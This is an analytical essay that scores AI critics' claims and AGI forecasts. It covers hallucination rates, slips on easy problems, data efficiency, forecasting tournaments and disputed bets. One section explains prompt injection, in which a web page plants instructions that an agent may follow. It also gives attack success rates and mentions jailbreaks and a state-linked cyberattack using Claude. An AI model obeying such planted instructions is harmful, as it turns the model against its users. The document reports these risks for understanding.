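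*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucination to how developers train and grade models. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, can't be worked out from similar facts, so a model that has seen one only once may not have learned it, although it can still produce a plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if that text contains no errors.

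Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

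*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average.

The argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or any particular network design, so hallucinations are weak evidence for LeCun's view that generating text one token at a time causes them.

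The testing company Artificial Analysis measures hallucinations with a set of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to get right, its hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists the rates for June: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 4.2%, the lowest rate of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right.

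If the rate still counts the same thing, Gemini gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. A model with GPT-5.5's rate that got 45% right would have given false answers to 47%. The 45% condition matters because a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for correct answers, but a model can do well on that measure and still give a false answer whenever it lacks the correct one.

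Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after citing 15 cases that didn't exist. The count depends on how many lawyers use AI and how carefully opponents check, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse.

Defenders correctly reply that hallucinations matter little in programming and formal mathematics, where a program can catch them, but this doesn't help someone asking about case law. The critics' claim has held so far, although by this measure the best model's hallucination rate in November was about a twentieth of GPT-5.5's in June.

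### Slips on easy and altered problems

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (December 2022), Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier tests but "still get tripped up", particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. He also expected it to make foolish errors that nobody could fully anticipate.

The best recent measurement comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single questions right, and they could get at least one variant right in every family. But on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families, and the best model did so in 92.4%.

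A 3% error rate explains most of the drop from 97% to 86%, because a model that makes independent mistakes at that rate will get four questions in a row right 88.5% of the time. The main finding is therefore the error rate of about 3% on very easy questions, which is still high for a system that can prove difficult theorems. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

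Defenders have long replied that new models fix the failures critics point out. Alexander made this argument in 2022 in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, and *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* repeated it in February 2025. Marcus had asked for a table of all the US states, and GPT-4o left some out. o1 listed all 50 when given the same request. Marcus agrees that particular examples get fixed but claims that others will take their place.

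The failures critics predicted have continued, but they are getting rarer. GPT-4 solved 87% fewer block-stacking problems when researchers disguised the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer on a harder set with a different disguise. The critics' claim has so far held in a much weaker form, though the remaining failures can still be embarrassing, as with the question about driving to the car wash.

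### Manipulation by text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the web pages it reads in the same form, as tokens. Someone who controls a page can add instructions to it, and the model may follow them. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. A related weakness is that users can talk a model out of its safety rules. In December 2022, Marcus predicted that these rules would always be either too easy to get around or too strict.

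Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 11.2% of the time with safeguards on. By November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, against a different set of attacks. Even a 1% rate is a concern because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

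Users can also still get around the rules. According to arrowtsx.dev, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 because of the risk from a single method of doing so.

Defenders point out that people also fall for scams, and that developers can limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money or deletes files. But they rarely claim to have solved prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The critics' claim has held so far, and unusually, the companies mostly agree with it.

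### Learning from far more data than people

In January 2018, Marcus listed "data hungry" first among deep learning's faults. The gap between how much text language models train on and how much language a child encounters has since grown. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on little text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times as much, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. Alibaba's Qwen3, an open model from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 270,000 times as much as the child encounters.

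These figures show how much text developers use, which may be more than the models need, since text costs little and more of it helps. Qwen3 can also answer more questions about law and chemistry than any child can. If LeCun's byte count for a four-year-old is right, people learn much more efficiently than models from words, but not obviously from raw data.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, since evolution has already shaped the brain a child is born with. On that view, the fair test is how fast a model learns after pretraining. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and a word list, about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But the leading models of March 2026 were far worse than people at learning the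 unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, even allowing for its harsh scoring.

Some defenders accept the claim. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". The claim has held so far, and it hasn't weakened at all with respect to the total amount of text.

### No learning on the job

Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a small neural network trained to add one to numbers lost that ability when they then trained it to add two, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers of language models avoid it mostly by not changing the weights after training. A model can use whatever is in its current text, but doing so doesn't change the model.

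LeCun criticized language models for lacking persistent memory, and Patel made the objection most clearly in June 2025. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes were, a beginner couldn't play well on the first try.

There is no equally good measurement of this fault, and the closest recent evidence is indirect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model could fall short for many reasons besides being unable to learn the job, so this result is only weak evidence of the fault.

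Defenders answer that agents can keep notes, that models can now read very long texts, and that companies release new versions every few months. Amodei also told Patel that models might become extremely capable without learning on the job. The critics' claim has held so far in the sense that a model's weights don't change as it works. It is unclear how much good notes make up for this, and that matters more to an employer than whether the weights change.

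### Marcus's seven predictions for GPT-4

Marcus published his seven predictions on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4's release.

- GPT-4 would make foolish errors and be hard to control. This came true.
- Its reasoning would be unreliable, and so would its medical advice. This came true, though GPT-4 did very well on medical exams.
- Hallucinations would be common, and others would eventually replicate much of the model. This came true, but Marcus later wrote that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared.
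- Programmers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other software. This came true for GPT-4 and failed for its successors. In OpenAI's tests, a 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complicated output formats less than 40% of the time. In August 2024 a version of GPT-4o, with a feature that blocked invalid tokens, did so every time.
- It would not be AGI, and without outside help it could not drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. This came true, as far as anyone has shown.
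- Making it follow human values would remain an unsolved problem. This came true.
- AI's focus would shift within a decade from scaling language models to combining them with other techniques, and AGI would come from more structured systems. This is not yet due.

Getting all six predictions right is impressive, but they were fairly easy to get right. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, and Marcus mentions knowing several people who had tried it. The predictions also gave no threshold for words like "common" and "unreliable", so most of them would have been true of a much better model too.

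Marcus later reissued nearly the same text, with the model's name changed, as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. The text fits GPT-5 less well. Developers were routinely connecting language models to other software by the time GPT-5 came out, and its valid plan of 1,729 steps is hard to reconcile with the prediction about longer and more complex scenarios.

### His 25 predictions for 2025

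Marcus divided his next list by confidence, with 17 predictions at high confidence, six at medium and two at low.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Came true |
| No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | High | Came true |
| AI models earn little or no profit | High | Came true |
| The US regulates little, and others look to Europe | High | First half came true; second cannot be scored |
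| AI safety institutes have little power to stop a dangerous model | High | Came true |
| Unreliability persists | High | Came true |
| Hallucinations persist | High | Came true |
| Reasoning mistakes persist | High | Came true |
| Agents stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly came true |
| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the cartoon robot maid | High | Came true |
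| OpenAI previews products long before wide release | High | Partly came true |
| AI replaces few if any radiologists | High | Came true |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities | High | Came true |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | High | Came true |
| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | High | Came true |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Came true |
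| Three statements he made just before OpenAI announced o3 | High | Cannot be scored from the list, which omits them |
| No company gets far ahead, and China and Europe catch up | Medium | China came close; Europe did not |
| Few companies adopt o3 widely | Medium | Cannot be scored |
| Business adoption stays tentative | Medium | Partly came true |
| AI companies' valuations may start to fall | Medium | Failed |
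| OpenAI's video generator Sora still gets physics wrong | Medium | Came true |
| Systems combining neural networks and symbols become much more prominent | Medium | Cannot be scored |
| AI may play an important part in a large cyberattack | Low | Arguably came true |
| There may be no huge, across-the-board leap over GPT-4 | Low | Probably came true |

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. The table has 13 that clearly came true, three that partly or mostly did, and one that is not spelled out in his list, so his count is only a little generous. His medium-confidence predictions did much worse, so his confidence levels were informative.

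Most of Marcus's high-confidence predictions were that something already true would stay true for another 12 months, so someone who predicted no change would have scored about as well. His list still has some value because he correctly rejected Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025.

The prediction about agents is harder to judge than most. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But it treats coding agents such as Claude Code as the exception, and programming is hardly a "very narrow" use.

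In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Few of the attacks succeeded, so people could disagree about whether this was a large cyberattack.

In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten Brundage tasks. That count may already be too low. One task is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's model had done this for ten of its own proofs in August, but the task requires doing it for arbitrary proofs by other people.

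### Profits and adoption

Marcus's economic claims have a worse record than his technical ones. He was right that the companies developing the leading models would not make much money in 2025. But he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and later admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He also thought OpenAI's valuation might fall, but it rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

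Marcus's claim that adoption would stay tentative described many large companies in 2025, but it fit the following year poorly, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold. Revenue doesn't prove that customers benefit. Marcus (2026), in *Marcus on AI*, lists the headline of an October post about a study that found it "very difficult" to find measurable financial gains from AI spending. A November 5 post announced that the bubble "may finally have popped", but it was about a fall in the markets, which doesn't show that the companies or their products collapsed. His claim about profits came true for 2025, but most of his warnings of a crash lack dates and cannot be scored.

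### A count of 2,218 claims

In March 2026 a programmer published the largest attempt to score Marcus's record, the "marcus-claims-dataset" on GitHub. According to davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, it covers 474 posts since May 2022 and contains 2,218 claims that the programmer considered testable. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims against the evidence as of March 2. Among those they could check, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on claims about specific technical faults.

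In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the author said the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. He thought the evidence most strongly contradicted the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as contrary evidence accumulated.

However, the scoring is weak. Claude judged each claim without recording its reasons or sources. ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and checked them against AI companies' own documents, which are unlikely to contain many admissions. No person checked the verdicts. When a reader asked why Claude had marked a claim about Tesla as supported, the author conceded there was no evidence trail and called the dataset closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict.

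The choice of claims may matter even more. One reader found that they included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". If Marcus writes in 50 posts that models hallucinate, that one fact can count as 50 correct claims. Another reader suggested discounting true claims that Marcus uses to support a false one. All the verdicts predate the mathematics results of the summer and autumn.

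The dataset is useful as an index of what Marcus wrote and when, and its general pattern agrees with his published lists. But the overall percentage depends so heavily on repeated claims that it is nearly meaningless. It would be better to score each theme once and have people check a random sample against named sources.

### Limits or stages

The five faults have lasted for years, but that alone doesn't make them limits of language models, because a problem that shrinks by half every year also persists. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, which is a reason to be careful about declaring limits.

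For hallucinations and careless slips, the rate matters more than whether any remain. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a small play-money market, gives a 67% chance that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029. If the question is taken literally, the chance should be close to 100%, since one false statement would be enough. A better test would give new questions to each generation of models and to people, then compare their error rates. If the models' rate keeps falling until it is below the human one, the problem was temporary. If it levels off well above the human rate despite serious efforts to reduce it, the critics will have good evidence of a limit. So far the figures look more like a temporary problem.

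Vulnerability to manipulation looks more like a limit, because the model has no separate channel for trusted instructions. An average attack success rate can't settle this, since attackers look for whatever still works. Showing otherwise would take a design that keeps instructions and information apart and holds up for a long time against skilled people rewarded for breaking it.

The two faults in learning are harder to classify, because they may be limits of today's training methods rather than of language models themselves. To test data efficiency, a laboratory could train successive designs on the same 100 million words and see whether they reach a 13-year-old's command of language. To test learning on the job, it could give a model and a new employee the same job for six months, let the model update its weights, and see whether it improved as much as the person without losing its old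 skills.

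## Dated forecasts of general intelligence and how forecasters scored

In April 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and gave it a slightly looser deadline of "probably next year, within two years", according to Sowetan's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024).

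Both deadlines have passed, the second in April 2026, and Musk's forecast has failed. By then the leading models knew more facts than any person, but a month earlier they had done far worse than people on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Musk said "probably", and if he meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as a 50% forecast would have scored. According to *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026), by June 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of the year, which is now less than four weeks away.

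LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that no method would produce human-level AI within two years. That forecast runs until late January 2027 and will very probably come true. In a Davos interview, transcribed in the Futurum Group's *The View from Davos with Meta's Yann LeCun*, he expected progress in the meantime to come from language models with "things bolted on", a fair description of reasoning training and tools. He may have been too cautious about agents, which he expected to become ubiquitous only in 10 to 15 years, according to ETCentric's *CES* (2025). Many programmers were using agents within a year, though "ubiquitous" has no threshold.

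Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mostly avoided dates. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", but didn't say when it would. A year later he said that we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI toward superintelligence, according to Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*. Neither statement can be scored. He was more specific in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", a forecast that came true, at least in mathematics.

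Amodei has given several dates. *How might we learn from top 20 AI* lists his forecast that AI will have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic sent this forecast to the US government in March 2025, specifying "most disciplines", including biology and engineering. The forecast is not quite due. The mathematics results are better than its critics expected, but the forecast will probably fail because models are weak at open-ended research.

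According to Slashdot's excerpt from Fortune, Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. This moved the Nobel-level deadline to January 2028, though for "multiple" fields instead of most. Weeks later, he told Patel that end-to-end software engineering might take one or two years. The one-year forecast is due next month and looks set to fail, since companies still need software developers.

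At the same meeting, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The scorecard lists his forecast as about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He and Amodei run competing laboratories with similar technology but disagree about the date, so knowing how the leading models work evidently isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive.

### AI 2027

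In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario AI 2027 with Scott Alexander and three others. In it, an AI company has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. But one co-author, Eli Lifland, gave 2030 as his median date for the superhuman programmer.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's date also changed because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he required for automating programming from three years to one year.

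*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by mid-2026 events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a leading company would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters graded themselves and left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the percentage is only a rough guide. They concede that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. They say their biggest error was about public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

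Their newer method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they assume that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder arrives is then

months = doubling time × log₂((required speedup − 1) / (present speedup − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present speedup of 2, a required speedup of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the date about 21 months away, in spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the present speedup, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimate theirs at 4, which would bring the date forward to the second half of 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to early 2030.

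The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, a late arrival won't show that the forecasts were wrong. The forecast of a superhuman programmer by March 2027 is not yet due.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) made more checkable forecasts than anyone else discussed here. The June 2026 scorecard graded eight of them: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Its author used Claude for much of the research and drafting and runs a website that promotes the scorecard, so the grades deserve checking.

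| Forecast from June 2024 | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Mostly came true |
| Models match specialists with PhDs on a hard science test, GPQA | One or two model generations | Came true |
| Worldwide AI investment reaches about $500 billion a year | About 2026 | Came true |
| AI investment passes $1 trillion a year | 2027 | Not yet due |
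| One big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Failed, on published figures |
| Open models fall far behind | Next couple of years | Failed |
| AGI | 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government starts an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

The scorecard supports the first verdict, on capability, with GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals. "Mostly" seems fairer than a full pass, because a model can do well on separate, clearly described tasks and still fall short as an employee, as the models in Epoch AI's trial did.

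Aschenbrenner's best technical forecast was about reasoning. Three months before o1 came out, he suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to notice its mistakes, and he imagined it writing "let me double check that". DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do much the same. But he had left OpenAI only that spring, and he said his essay drew on San Francisco gossip as well as public information, so he may have heard about the work already under way.

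He was less accurate about how the progress would happen. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, leading models in early 2026 would have used about 30 times as much training computation as GPT-4, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times as much. The scorecard cites a June 2025 audit that found his trend "roughly supported", so he may still be right about the largest training runs, but some of the best models were made without runs that large.

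He expected investment to double every year from about $150 billion in 2024. According to the scorecard, actual investment exceeded his forecast. A May headline in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026) suggests that four companies may together reach the figure he predicted for the whole world.

Aschenbrenner also thought that electricity would limit growth more than chips would, and that natural gas was the quickest way to get more of it. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a planned data center in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner also urged the US to keep such data centers out of the Middle East, but developers are building one in the United Arab Emirates with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

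Aschenbrenner's $100 billion forecast was about when a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would earn that much revenue a year from AI products and from selling access to its models. He called his answer a naive extrapolation. It was also slightly off by his own assumptions. Revenue of $10 billion a year in early 2025, doubling every six months, would reach $100 billion about 20 months later, in autumn 2026.

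A review in March 2026 compared the forecast with about $60 billion, which the scorecard describes as the most generous figure. No single company had reported that much. By May, Microsoft had reported an annual rate of $37 billion and Amazon $15 billion, while Google and Meta had published no comparable number. The technology critic Ed Zitron, quoted by beSpacific, attributes at least 71% of Microsoft's figure to OpenAI, which would leave at most about $11 billion without it.

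Anthropic has since come closer, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. However, the deadline had passed, and Aschenbrenner had more established companies in mind. He was right that AI revenue would grow extremely fast, but he expected too much of it to go to those companies.

In *Am I meant to be impressed*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron calls the revenues "deeply embarrassing" and puts Microsoft's at around 1% of its AI spending. But he divides one month's revenue by several years of spending. A full year's revenue at the same rate would be about 13% of that spending, which is still low for so large an investment, though much of the equipment is new.

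**Open models.** Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing their methods. The scorecard puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max only three to six months behind, and calls this his clearest miss. A commenter objects that open models are still far behind the frontier. The AI 2027 team gives some support to both views. It cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about four months, but doubts it because China didn't seem to have a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Even a gap of about eight months would be much smaller than the lead Aschenbrenner described.

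He had allowed that the lead would disappear if the laboratories leaked their secrets. Some people accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, which could count as a kind of leak. He stated this exception in advance, but it still makes the forecast hard to refute. The scorecard's "wrong" verdict would be withdrawn if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

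**AGI by 2027.** For this forecast to come true, a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer must exist by the end of 2027. Models can already choose some experiments well, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were still far from doing the whole job. The claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" is compatible with any outcome, but the claim that it is "on course" will be wrong if no such system exists by then.

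### The 2022 forecasting tournament

None of these people gave probabilities for enough questions to reveal much about their skill. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many more probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament's 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting).

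By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
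| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question, the specialists' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, close to the worst possible. The specialists were almost as doubtful as Christiano had been in his bet with Yudkowsky.

The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology: they expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists' forecast was even higher. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

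The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. It would have predicted AI benchmark scores very poorly.

Several AI questions will be settled in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. Relying on one person's judgment makes the question easy to settle, but the forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

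### The AI Digest survey for 2025

More than 400 people took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, around the end of 2024. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
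|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
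| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judges the benchmark forecasts to be mostly right. That is a little generous, because Epoch first compared the OSWorld forecast with a result of 66.3% and later corrected the result upward. With the correction, progress beat the median forecast by more than 12 percentage points on two of the five benchmarks.

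The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The three companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, but many respondents who gave reasons had expected it to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

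The 2026 survey has no results yet. It closed to new entries on January 25, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Questions such as the one in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* depend on data up to December 31.

### Whether forecasters were too slow or too fast

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. This supports the first half of the common claim that AI improves faster on tests than forecasters expect and changes the economy more slowly. By the end of 2024, however, the respondents to the AI Digest survey, who were mostly enthusiasts, were close on most benchmarks. They had learned to expect rapid improvement, and they may have been more optimistic than the tournament's participants to begin with.

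The revenue figures contradict the second half. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom". Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high, but he had predicted that one established company would, within about two years, earn ten times the revenue OpenAI hoped for. Customers may also be paying for tools that haven't yet made them more productive, so forecasts of AI's wider economic effects could still prove too fast.

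Forecasters most clearly overestimated public and political reactions. The survey's respondents predicted over three times as much public concern as the polls found, and AI 2027 made its largest error on a similar question.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show when general intelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track. But those who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well. They may think more work will remain between high benchmark scores and human-level AI.

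### The 2026 panel

The most cautious recent dates come from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
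- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This standard is much higher than Aschenbrenner's, because a system that could replace every AI researcher might still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant.

The dates are also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median of 80%, and then gave a year assuming this happened. Combining the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, which reaches 50% in the later 2050s. The experts still gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same assumption, or about 20% without it.

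The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. Its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's November figure of 27 hours for the 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of more than five hours, which at the current pace would reach eight in early 2027. Cotra had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but conceded within weeks that this was too low.

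An earlier forecast from the same panel was too slow, but its Brier score doesn't reflect that. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis a year later. The forecast scores a respectable 0.16, and it would have scored the same if the proof had taken until 2039.

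## Vague claims, shifting standards and disputed bets

Marcus counts all seven of his main predictions for 2024 as correct. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, gave him 3.25 out of seven. They mostly agreed about what had happened that year but disagreed about what the predictions meant.

### Vague wording

Marcus listed the predictions in a tweet in March 2024. In his year-end review, he called them "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Habryka scored the list by writing down the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fit the year better.

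This inversion test works well for "No robust solution to hallucinations". The opposite prediction is that somebody would find a robust solution. Nobody did, so both men marked the original as correct.

Marcus's prediction of "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" is harder to judge. Habryka gave him no credit for it because he thought the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 made the opposite clearly true. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick, that nearly everyone had expected it soon, and that it hadn't come out. His claim about expectations has some support, since a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025.

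Marcus was right if the words in parentheses define "massive advance" and wrong if they only give an example. The first reading is a little odd, because OpenAI could have made the prediction wrong just by calling o1 "GPT-5". But both readings are fair, so the prediction cannot be scored.

A participant in the same discussion suggested the clearer prediction that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through more pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That would have come true, but he added that few people he knew would have disagreed with it. A vague prediction can seem both bold and accurate if readers first interpret it as a strong claim and later score it as a weak one.

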